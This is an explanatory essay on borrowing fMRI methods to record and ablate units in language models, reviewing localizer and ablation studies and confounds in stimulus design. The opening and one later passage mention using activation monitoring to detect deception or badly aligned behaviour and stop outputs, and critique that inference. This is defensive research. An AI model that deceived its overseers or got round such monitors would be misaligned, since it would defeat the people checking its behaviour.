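# Recording neural network activations across controlled inputs, as fMRI does for brains: what it can and cannot show

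## What a brain scanner measures and what a network recording measures

Activation mapping is a method for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher gives a network two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, records the numbers the network computes internally for each input, and looks for those that differ between the two sets. One set might contain questions about pathology and the other questions about unrelated subjects. The method takes its design from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which neuroscientists have used since the early 1990s to find which parts of the human brain respond to a task. Researchers use activation mapping to find which parts of a network deal with a given kind of input. Some also hope to detect unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception, before it shows in the output.

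In three decades of fMRI, neuroscientists have developed many experimental designs and statistical tests, and much of this work also applies to neural networks. But some of the tests compensate for weaknesses of the scanner that a network recording does not have, and others rely on features of brain tissue that a network lacks. Working out which tests apply to networks requires some knowledge of what each instrument records.

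### The blood-oxygen signal

An fMRI scanner detects changes in the blood around brain cells, not the cells' electrical activity. When the neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the tissue consumes. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, distorts the surrounding magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. The extra oxygenated blood displaces this deoxygenated haemoglobin, so the scanner picks up a slightly stronger signal from that patch. Neuroscientists call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

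The fMRI signal typically changes by only 0.6 to 0.8% of its baseline during brain activity, although local blood flow rises by 30 to 50% and oxygen use by 10 to 15%, according to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of fMRI. Other events can easily hide or imitate a change of that size. Slight head movements shift the image and disturb the magnetic field. Breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the whole brain and can look like a response to the task. The signal can also drop out altogether near the sinuses and ear canals.

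The fMRI signal is also slow, peaking 4 to 6 seconds after the neural activity that caused it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard model, in which the signal returns to baseline at about 12 seconds, dips slightly below it, and settles only after 25 to 30 seconds. Reading a sentence takes a few seconds, so the responses to its separate words overlap heavily.

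The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one reading per voxel at each time point. According to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004), the best scanners of that time had voxels about the size of a grain of rice, with about 150,000 in a typical brain. Published counts of the cells inside a voxel disagree widely. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* gives 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres, plus about twice as many supporting cells. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives 1 to 2 million "neurons and other cells" for one cubic millimetre. Even on the lower count, a voxel the size of a rice grain (9 cubic millimetres) pools well over 100,000 neurons, and the responses of two groups of cells with opposite preferences can cancel out within it.

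Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, concluded that the BOLD signal reflects the input to a region and the processing within it rather than the output it sends elsewhere. He reviewed experiments that combined scanning with electrode recordings in monkeys. In some cases the neurons had stopped firing entirely, but the blood response continued undiminished and electrical signs of incoming activity remained strong. Inhibition also uses energy, so a region can appear active while its output falls. Logothetis attributes these limits to the brain's circuitry and does not expect better scanners to remove them.

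More recent work has also questioned the link between the signal and energy use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 healthy people during calculation and memory tasks, and estimated oxygen use alongside the ordinary BOLD signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This does not undermine fMRI as a whole, because across the areas where the signal rose during calculation, oxygen use rose by 3.1%, as the standard account predicts. The mismatch was clearest where the signal fell. The oxygen figures are estimates computed from several kinds of MRI scan, which makes the count of single voxels less secure than the regional averages, so a rise across a whole region is safer to interpret.

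### Comparing two conditions

A single reading from a voxel means little, because the baseline varies from place to place for reasons unrelated to thought. fMRI studies therefore compare conditions. In a block design, the oldest and simplest arrangement, a participant might tap their fingers for 30 seconds, rest for 30 seconds, and repeat. The analyst then fits the same equation to each voxel separately:

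$$Y = X\beta + \epsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the voxel's signal over time. $X$ contains the expected response and nuisance factors such as head movement. The expected response is the on/off pattern of the task, smoothed and delayed to allow for the slow blood response. $\beta$ gives the size of each effect, and $\epsilon$ is whatever remains. If the $\beta$ for the task differs reliably from zero, the analyst marks the voxel as active. The coloured patches on a published brain image map these test results.

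A contrast is the difference in response between a target condition and a control condition, and its meaning depends on the control. The contrast between finger tapping and rest picks out activity related to movement, but also to attention to the instruction and sensation in the fingertips. A localizer is a standard contrast that neuroscientists use to find the same kind of region in each participant.

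With tens of thousands of voxels, some will pass the test by chance. A common remedy is to accept a result only if the active voxels form a contiguous cluster above a minimum size, because real activity tends to cover adjoining voxels. Analysts also often average each voxel with its neighbours before testing, which is called spatial smoothing. Both procedures assume that position in the brain carries information about function.

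### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

The network first converts each token into a list of numbers. The list has several hundred entries in small models and many thousands in large ones. It then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token position separately. Neither block replaces the list. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the existing one. If $x$ is the list at one position, then, leaving out some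 rescaling steps, a layer does the following:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x \text{ and the lists at earlier positions})$$
$$x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer works on the sum so far, so what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a score for each possible next token.

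A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output, and an activation is a unit's value at a given token position in a given input. The feed-forward blocks also contain internal units, which researchers call neurons by analogy with brain cells. In a model with 12 layers that each output 768 numbers per token, the layer outputs alone give 9,216 activations per token. Activations differ from weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input.

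A network's activations are numbers in a computer's memory, so a few lines of code can copy them out as the network runs, without any special instrument.

### The two measurements side by side

| | fMRI | Recording from a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity | The number that a unit outputs |
| Smallest element | A voxel with tens of thousands of neurons or more | One unit at one token position |
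| Timing | Peak 4 to 6 seconds after the activity | Exact layer and token position, no delay |
| Coverage | Whole brain, with gaps near the sinuses and ear canals | Every unit, for anyone who holds the weights |
| Same stimulus twice | Two different readings | The same numbers, apart from rounding |
| Neighbouring elements | Share tissue and blood supply | Often unrelated |
| Intervention | Rare and mostly medical | Possible for any activation |

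On most of these rows the network recording is the better measurement, but customers of a closed commercial model normally see only its text and cannot record its activations. Identical runs can also differ in the last decimal places if the hardware adds numbers in a different order. If the program picks each next token partly at random, two runs on the same prompt will soon contain different text, so their activations will differ too.

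An fMRI study repeats a stimulus partly to average out noise from the scanner, the participant's heartbeat and their wandering attention. Network recordings do not have this noise, so repeating a prompt produces the same activations and adds no information. All the variation in a set of recordings comes from differences between the inputs. A significance test on activations therefore assesses whether a difference would hold for other inputs of the same kind, and its reliability depends on how well the sample represents those inputs. A researcher who tests ten prompts has only ten observations, even though each activation is computed precisely.

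In *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) applied the fMRI block design to a language model. They note that recording each value separately avoids the spatial averaging of a voxel but also gives up the data reduction that averaging brings. Their very small model produced 259,744 values per token, more than the number of voxels the size of a rice grain in a brain.

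The analogy fails most clearly for spatial layout, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle the neurons of a feed-forward block, shuffle the connecting weights to match, and get a network that gives the same output for every input. Spatial smoothing and the cluster rule therefore have no direct counterpart. Averaging a unit with its neighbours in the list would mix unrelated quantities, and a run of adjacent active units is no more credible than the same number scattered across the layer. Networks also have no equivalent of the standard brain atlas that lets neuroscientists compare one person with another. If engineers train the same design twice from different random starting values, unit 411 in one copy need not correspond to unit 411 in the other.

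A network's layers run in a fixed order and tokens have positions in the text, so it is meaningful to say that a difference appears halfway through the layers, at the last word of the question. This kind of location is much coarser than a place in the cortex.

The other large difference is that researchers can intervene more easily on a network than on a brain. In people, doctors can test a brain map by interfering with the tissue mainly during surgery, when they stimulate the exposed cortex and observe which abilities falter. Koc and colleagues collected studies that compared such tests with fMRI maps. For movement, fMRI found up to 85% of the sites that stimulation identified. For language, estimates of the same rate ranged from 59 to 100% across studies, and estimates of the share of irrelevant sites that fMRI correctly ruled out ranged from 0 to 97%. A brain map made by contrasting conditions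 can thus be a poor guide to the tissue that a patient needs for speech. With a network, a researcher can run the equivalent test on any unit within minutes by setting its activation to zero or to its average and observing how the output changes.

### From image networks to a language model in a "scanner"

The practice of recording a network's responses to labelled inputs took shape in work on images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to attach a concept to individual units in image-recognition networks, and remarked on the likeness between their procedure and the way neuroscientists study biological neurons. They assembled a collection of images in which human annotators had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each object, part, material or texture appears. They then ran the images through a network and noted where each unit responded most strongly, taking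 the top 0.5% of its activations. For every pairing of a unit with one of 1,197 concepts, they computed the overlap between the unit's strong responses and the marked area:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area in both the response and the concept}}{\text{area in either one}}$$

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since a unit can pass with most of its response outside the marked area. They report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the best match. They also had human raters check the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise places. At the last of the five layers studied, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer,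 the figures were 37% and 82%.

Their most important experiment tested whether single units deserve this attention. They randomly rotated the axes of that last layer's 256 units, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it and perform exactly as before. If concepts lay equally in every direction, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original units did. Instead, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which shows that the original units were special, at least in that layer. This 2017 result from an image network does not settle whether units, mixtures of units or something else are the best elements to record in a language model.

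Nencka and colleagues took the analogy with brain imaging further by copying its experimental design. They tested Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta with about 125 million weights. They used ChatGPT to write 100 short prompts for each of five fields (political science, medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology and pathology), along with six sets of control prompts on other topics. For each field, an experiment alternated eleven "off" blocks of control prompts with ten "on" blocks of prompts from that field. Each block was a single prompt, to which the model generated up to ten tokens. Each token counted as one time point, like one image from a scanner. Two further experiments used random strings of words, or a second set of mixed topics, in place of a field. The group ran all seven experiments five times with new prompts.

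They fitted the simplest form of the fMRI equation to each of the 259,744 values, with a baseline and a term equal to 1 in "on" blocks and 0 in "off" blocks. They did not have to allow for a blood response, because a network has none. They counted a value as active if it passed a threshold of p = 0.0001 after correcting for the number of tests.

Each field produced its own set of active values. Repeated runs of the same field overlapped far more than runs of different fields, and the two different fields that overlapped most were medical imaging and pathology. The two random experiments produced few active values. The group then held back one run and built a template for each field from the values that were active in at least three of the other four. For all five fields, the correct template had the largest share of its values active in the held-back run.

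This shows that activations carry stable information about a prompt's topic, but it shows less about how the model works. Prompts in the same field share vocabulary as well as subject matter, and the design doesn't separate the two. The group recorded from every module of the model, so the 259,744 values should include the final scores for possible next tokens, which would change with the topic in any model that writes relevant text. The analysis also treated each of the ten tokens from a prompt as a separate time point, although they are not independent observations. The experiment with mixed topics in both conditions partly addresses this problem, because it would have produced many active values if chance differences between prompts were enough to cause them.

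The image networks have long been superseded, and Galactica-125M was already, by the group's own estimate, 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the leading models of 2023. The reasoning in both studies is still used, and the uses that Nencka and colleagues proposed for their maps depend on two different claims.

They suggested that engineers could shrink a model by pruning every unit that a task does not activate. This assumes that the units that respond to pathology, for example, are also the ones the model needs to answer questions about pathology. But a unit can respond to a topic without contributing to the answer, and the group did not carry out the pruning, which they compared to brain lesions.

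They also suggested that if a set of units is associated with badly aligned behaviour, an operator could monitor those units and stop the output when they become active. This assumes that activation differences show what the network is doing. Neuroscientists call this kind of argument, from a pattern to the process behind it, reverse inference. It fails whenever something else can produce the same pattern.

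A match between a model's activations and brain activity can often be explained by something other than shared processing. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes models trained only on written text whose internal activations nevertheless predict activity in the human auditory cortex, as if the models processed sound. Word length explained the match. Words with more letters tend to have more sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters will appear to represent the number of sounds. When Toneva's group located the word-length information inside the model and disrupted it, the prediction immediately failed. Toneva writes that they doubted the match only because the auditory cortex is already fairly well understood.

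## A complete study: finding language units in language models

Nencka and colleagues mapped the values in a small model that respond to a topic, but they did not switch any of them off to see whether the model needed them. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) took that step in *The LLM Language Network*. They borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, ran it on 18 language models, and picked out a small set of units in each. They then compared these units with the brain areas and measured how the models performed without them. They based most of their design choices on the human test.

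### How neuroscientists find the language areas

Brains differ in layout, so the same coordinates can fall in functionally different tissue in two people. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) compares this with the Gulf Stream, whose point of departure from the American coast can shift by up to a hundred kilometres. A sailor therefore has to find the current by measuring water temperature instead of relying on a fixed map position. Neuroscientists can similarly run a localizer on each participant, mark the voxels that respond, and test their hypotheses on those voxels with new data. This requires only a handful of tests instead of tens of thousands.

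Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues built such a localizer for language in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (2010). Their participants read sentences, such as "The dog chased the cat all day long", and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "Boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". To make the non-words, they cut the content words of real sentences into syllables, changed a sound in any syllable that was itself an English word, and recombined the pieces. This gave the words and non-words similar lengths and letter combinations. Subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences removes most of the activity involved in seeing letters and sounding them out. The remaining activity should relate to what words mean and how they combine.

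Sentences are also more interesting than gibberish, so greater attention could explain the difference. In a second experiment, the group asked participants to remember whether a particular word or non-word had just appeared. This is harder with non-words, so any effect of attention should have increased the response to them, but sentences still produced the stronger response in similar areas. In a third experiment, the group found the same contrast when people listened instead of reading.

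The group settled on 13 regions, each present in at least 80% of participants. The results also confirmed the need to test each person separately, since even the most consistent voxels passed the test in only 18 of 25 people. Within the 13 regions, one person's activation maps from different runs had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.10 for maps from different people. The original localizer took 15 to 20 minutes. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes a faster version. It also describes the selection rule that is now standard, which keeps the 10% of voxels that respond most strongly to language within each of five broad areas.

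Neuroscientists call these regions the language network. They lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere and respond much less to arithmetic or music than to sentences. As further evidence that these regions specialize in language, AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients who had severe language problems after damage to them but could still calculate and reason about other people's beliefs.

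Two other networks support such abilities. The multiple-demand network responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, whether the task involves words, numbers or shapes. It lies in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes of both hemispheres. The theory-of-mind network responds when people reason about what someone believes, wants or intends. It lies mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline of the cortex.

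Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on fMRI, and others who doubt that language is separate from its uses at all. A task can also activate the network without needing it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that this happens when people understand events without words.

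### Moving the test from voxels to units

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, taken from the materials for the human localizer. A person in a scanner typically sees 96 of each. The researchers recorded the activation of every unit at the output of every layer, using only the last token of each stimulus. The attention blocks can bring information from the whole string into the activations at that token.

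They then ranked the units by how much larger their activations were for sentences than for non-words, using the t-value, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty. In most of the analyses they kept the top 1%. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has

$$32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$$

units in total, and the top 1% comes to about 1,310. The group call this set the model's language network.

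Neuroscientists search for responsive voxels within broad areas where most people have them. Networks have no standard atlas to narrow the search, so AlKhamissi and colleagues searched each whole model at once and could select units from any layer. The selected units came from similar layers before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

The way the stimuli were shortened may have weakened the match between the two conditions. The program that divides text into tokens usually keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into several pieces, so twelve non-words take up more tokens than twelve ordinary words. To equalise the lengths, the group cut every stimulus to at most twelve tokens. This would leave most of a sentence intact but could remove half or more of a non-word string, and the last token might then fall in the middle of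 a non-word. Some of the selected units could be responding to these differences.

Any ranking also has a top 1%, even in a network with no specialised units. Saxe and colleagues warned neuroscientists that the name of a region is "a tool, not a conclusion", and the same applies to calling these units language units. The case for a language network depends on what the group did with the units after selecting them.

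### How the selected units respond

The group first recorded the units' responses to four kinds of new stimuli, which Fedorenko and colleagues had also used: sentences, lists of real words, "Jabberwocky" sentences and lists of invented words. These differ in whether they contain real words and whether they have sentence structure. Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, keep English grammar but replace the content words with invented ones.

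| Condition | Real words | Sentence structure | Example (opening words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | The speech that the politician prepared |
| Word lists | Yes | No | In because new robbery soon every |
| Jabberwocky | No | Yes | After the bonter melivered the perlen |
| Non-word lists | No | No | Was during cusarist fick prell pront |

In the human language network, sentences produce the strongest response and non-word lists the weakest, with word lists and Jabberwocky in between. Averaged over ten models, the selected units had a similar profile. They also responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Randomly chosen units had a different profile, so the pattern is not common to the whole model.

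The gap between sentences and non-words generalises to the new stimuli, but we can learn little else from it because the researchers chose the units for showing it. The other conditions are more informative because they were not used in the selection. But they do not show that the units process grammar or meaning. Word lists and Jabberwocky both resemble ordinary text more than non-word lists do and less than sentences do, so a unit that merely tracked how closely the input resembled the model's training text could produce the same order.

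### What the models lose without them

The group next switched off, or ablated, the selected units to test whether the models depend on them. They ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models, from GPT-2 Large to the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, using three different random sets.

They used three collections of language tests. SyntaxGym tests knowledge of sentence structure. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar or meaning, and the model should assign the higher probability to the correct one. GLUE covers broader tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

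Ablating 0.125% of the units, chosen for their response to language, caused a clear drop in performance. The group report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.8 for language units, large by convention, and 0.1 for random units. The following table averages the three collections of tests, in per cent. The bottom row is calculated from the published scores of all ten models.

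| Model | Intact | 0.125% of units ablated (language) | 1% ablated (language) | 1% ablated (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 | 45 | 38 | 60 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 76 | 69 | 37 | 73 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 75 | 56 | 76 |
| Mean of ten models | 73 | 61 | 45 | 71 |

For Gemma-2B, 0.125% is only 46 units, but ablating them lowered its SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct hardly changed at that level, and its scores fell far only after a larger ablation. At 1%, several models scored close to 50% on BLiMP, the score expected from guessing. The intact models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the group ablated 1% of its language units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" instead. It still completed the phrase correctly when they ablated the same number of random units.

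This is much stronger evidence than a map of responses. A contrast that takes little compute and uses no information about the model's errors identified units that the model depends on far more than on most others. But the result doesn't show whether those units are specialised for language. A model that can only repeat "fool" would fail any test, so the ablation may have damaged something that every task requires. To find out, the group would have needed to ablate the same units and test an ability that should survive if they are specialised for language.

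The differences between GLUE tasks come closest to such a test. Ablation lowered performance much more on judging grammar and sentiment than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences from a text, and the researchers suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units. But some of the smaller models scored below 50% on GLUE even before ablation, so their scores on some tasks may have had little room to fall.

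### Predicting brain recordings

The group also asked whether the selected units carry the same information as the human language network. They gave the models sentences that people had read in a scanner, then fitted a linear regression to predict the brain's response to each sentence from the models' activations. They tested the regression on sentences left out of the fitting by correlating its predictions with the recorded responses. They used two datasets, one from 5 people who each read 1,000 short sentences and one from 15 people who read passages on various topics.

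Language units predicted the recordings better than random units did, but only in small sets. The advantage was statistically reliable for sets of up to 0.0625% of a model's units with the passages and up to 0.25% with the short sentences, or 81 and 327 units in LLaMA-2-7B. With 1% of the units (1,310 in that model), random sets did about as well. Information that helps predict the brain's response therefore seems to be more concentrated in the language units, but a large enough random sample of the model's units also contains it.

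One shared property may account for much of the match, as with word length in Toneva's example. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes most of the match to the meanings of words. A model could represent those meanings and still combine them quite differently from a human reader.

### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried the localizers for the other two brain networks on ten instruction-tuned models. They averaged activations over all the tokens in each stimulus, instead of using only the last token's. For the multiple-demand network, they contrasted 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15.

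For theory of mind, they used ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, maps or other records. In one belief story, a family leaves a game at 3–3 and does not learn that it later ended 5–3. In one record story, old books describe a country as prosperous after its economy has collapsed. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of something that is no longer true, but only the belief stories involve a person's mind. The prompts kept the instruction given to human participants to press a button for "true" or "false".

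The group ablated the top 1% of units from each localizer. They tested the units from the reasoning localizer on multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty, and those from the theory-of-mind localizer on short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. They report specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for theory of mind in four.

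LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct came close to the ideal result for theory of mind. Its accuracy on questions about false beliefs fell from 81% to 65% when the group ablated the selected units, but only to 77% when they ablated random ones. Ablating the selected units made no difference on questions about true beliefs. But in Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating random units did as much harm as ablating the selected ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, it did far more harm, lowering accuracy on false beliefs from 82% to 47%, while ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered it only to 77%.

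The evidence for reasoning is weaker still. The group expected the ablation to lower accuracy most on the hardest questions, and named Phi-3.5-Mini as one of the three models that fit this pattern. But in their published scores, that model lost 14 percentage points on the easiest questions and less than 5 on the hardest. Its accuracy on the hardest questions was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had less room to fall. Ablating the selected units lowered its accuracy more than ablating random ones at every level of difficulty, which suggests that the selected units matter for these questions but not that they deal with difficulty.

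Some of the negative results may have equally simple causes. Two of the models scored close to chance on the mathematics questions even before ablation, and ablation cannot reveal the units behind an ability that a model lacks. The theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories in each condition. That is enough to find the network in people, but with over 100,000 units to rank, accidental differences between the stories can push many irrelevant units into the top 1%. The units it selected were spread more widely across the layers than those from the other two localizers, which the group suggest may be due to the small number of stories.

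The announcement from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the group work, was less cautious than the paper. *New preprint* (2025) claims that the group found units mirroring all three brain networks, but does not mention that units for two of these networks appeared in a minority of the models.

### Whether language separates from thought

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model with more than 13 billion weights and used only one benchmark for each of the two other abilities. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) later extended the tests of those abilities to models with up to 90 billion weights.

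They also concede that they did not find the separation between language and thought that neuroscientists report in the brain. A person who has lost much of their language can still do a sum written in figures or work out a puzzle from pictures. The models in this study receive every task as text, so without their language units they cannot understand the question and fail even if the units for reasoning are intact.

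Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a way around this problem. Their group includes Fedorenko, who led the work on the human localizer. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks, which covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then scored every neuron in the feed-forward blocks:

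$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. The second factor is the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the altered detail and affects the answer, whereas a localizer tests only whether the neuron responds.

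Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with those from the altered prompt. Doing this to language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points and on tasks from the other three domains by less than 0.5. The models then made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason. When physical-reasoning neurons were damaged instead, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

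Han and colleagues demonstrated the separation that AlKhamissi and colleagues could not, but the two groups picked out different things. A contrast between sentences and gibberish picks out everything a model does only with readable text, and later reasoning may depend on much of it. A pair of prompts that differ only in "key" and "keys" isolates the neurons that determine whether the model produces "is" or "are", and a model can lose those and still follow the question. Han and colleagues therefore show that some of a model's grammatical machinery is separate from its reasoning, but not that a model can reason without understanding the text.

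It is also doubtful that language units form one network. In the brain, the same regions respond to both grammar and word meaning. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar unity in five models. For each of ten tasks, they found the circuit, which is the smallest part of the model that can perform the task when everything else is disabled. Circuits for grammar and word meaning overlapped little with one another or with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge. The language circuits still had something in common, because a circuit for one language task performed other language tasks better than it performed reasoning or factual ones.

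The overlaps that Han and colleagues measured were also modest, averaging 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. A localizer based on a single contrast cannot detect this kind of division, because it returns one list of units no matter how many mechanisms contributed to it.

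## Choosing the inputs and the control condition

Researchers choose the stimuli before recording anything, and that choice largely determines what they can conclude from a contrast, such as the one between sentences and non-words.

### Subtraction and pure insertion

The logic of these comparisons goes back to the reaction-time experiments of F. C. Donders, a nineteenth-century Dutch physiologist. In an example from Phillips's course slides, *Experimental Design*, a participant first presses a button whenever a light comes on, and then only when the light is green. The second task takes longer, and subtracting the first time from the second should give the time needed to identify the colour. Brain-imaging researchers later subtracted one scan from another in the same way and called the method cognitive subtraction.

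The method works only if the extra process leaves the rest of the task unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. It can fail even in the button task, because someone who may have to hold back the press might also prepare the movement less fully. The difference in time would then include the effect of weaker preparation as well as the extra process.

Friston and colleagues argued in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) that brains do not satisfy this assumption. They tested it on object naming, which requires a person to recognise an object and retrieve the sound of its name. Name retrieval strongly changed how the inferotemporal cortex, in the lower part of the temporal lobe, responded to recognised objects, but it did not activate this area by itself. A researcher who studied name retrieval without objects would therefore have concluded that the area played no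 part in it. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price called the belief that an activation belongs to the added process their own "first misconception".

Their remedy was the factorial design, in which a researcher varies two things independently and records every combination. The four kinds of stimuli that Fedorenko and colleagues used form such a design. Let A stand for real words and B for invented ones, and let 1 stand for sentence structure and 2 for a plain list. The interaction measures how far the effect of structure depends on the kind of word:

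$$\text{interaction} = (A_1 - A_2) - (B_1 - B_2)$$

The table gives invented activations for three units.

| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences ($A_1$) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Word lists ($A_2$) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Jabberwocky ($B_1$) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Non-word lists ($B_2$) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Localizer contrast ($A_1 - B_2$) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction | (8 − 8) − (2 − 2) = 0 | (8 − 5) − (5 − 2) = 0 | (8 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 6 |

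The localizer contrast is 6 for all three units, although they behave differently. Unit P responds to real words but not to structure. Unit Q's response rises by 3 for real words and by another 3 for structure. Unit R responds only when both are present.

Units like R arise easily in a network. Suppose a feed-forward neuron outputs only the amount by which its weighted input exceeds 3, and that real words and sentence structure contribute 2 each. The neuron outputs 0 when only one is present and 1 when both are. Feed-forward blocks apply a similar nonlinearity in every layer, so pure insertion is no safer an assumption for a transformer than for a brain.

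AlKhamissi and colleagues did record all four conditions, but they reported the average profile of units they had already selected with the single contrast. An average can hide the distinction again. If half of the units responded only to real words (8, 8, 2, 2) and the other half only to structure (8, 2, 8, 2), their average would be 8, 5, 5, 2, the same as unit Q's profile. To separate these cases, a researcher has to compute the interaction for each unit.

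Accounts differ on how far neuroscience has moved away from studying components in isolation. Friston and Price wrote that their department had used only designs with two or more factors for nearly a decade. But *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* says that studying isolated components is still the leading approach, long after researchers recognised that pure insertion is untenable.

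### Matching the two conditions

A factorial design separates only the factors the researcher chose to vary, so everything else has to be equal across conditions. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025), a guide to a related brain-imaging method, advises matching the control to the target as closely as possible. If participants see 30 different faces, for example, they should also see 30 different houses, not the same five repeated. The guide also warns against using rest as a control, because people at rest think about their shopping or a recent argument. A string of random characters isn't a neutral baseline for a language model either, because it has properties of its own, including a length and a very unusual vocabulary.

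Suppose a researcher wants to find units that respond when a model has to work out what someone believes. The target stimulus is a short story for the model to complete:

*Anna put the keys in the drawer and wrote it down. While she was out, Ben moved them to the shelf. In Anna's mind, the keys are in the*

A poor control would be another text about outdated information:

*The 1987 cadastral survey depicts a reservoir. It has been drained. Is the reservoir full today? Answer yes or no:*

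A better control repeats the target story and changes one word of the last sentence:

*In Anna's notes, the keys are in the*

| Possible confound | Target and poor control | Target and better control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 words against 20 | 29 words each; the researcher also checks the number of tokens |
| Token frequency | Everyday words against "cadastral" | "Mind" and "notes" are both common; a frequency list shows how closely they match |
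| Vocabulary | Hardly any words in common | One word differs, and the researcher varies it from pair to pair ("memory" and "diary", for instance) |
| Position | The recorded token comes later in the target | The changed word and the recorded token have the same positions |
| Topic | Household objects against land surveying | The same story |
| Answer format | A place against "yes" or "no" | A place, and the same one ("drawer") |

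Answer format is easy to overlook. A model's activations at the last token of a prompt help to determine the next token, so a contrast between stories that end in a place and questions that end in "yes" or "no" will pick out units that prepare those answers. Word frequency can also confound a comparison, partly because rare words, like non-words, take up more tokens. Brain studies have a similar problem with predictability. *An information theory account of cognitive control* points out that a difference in activation between two tasks may reflect how much information each contains or how probable its events are, yet researchers almost never measure that information. The equivalent check in a language model is to compare how predictable the two texts are, using the probabilities the model assigns to their tokens.

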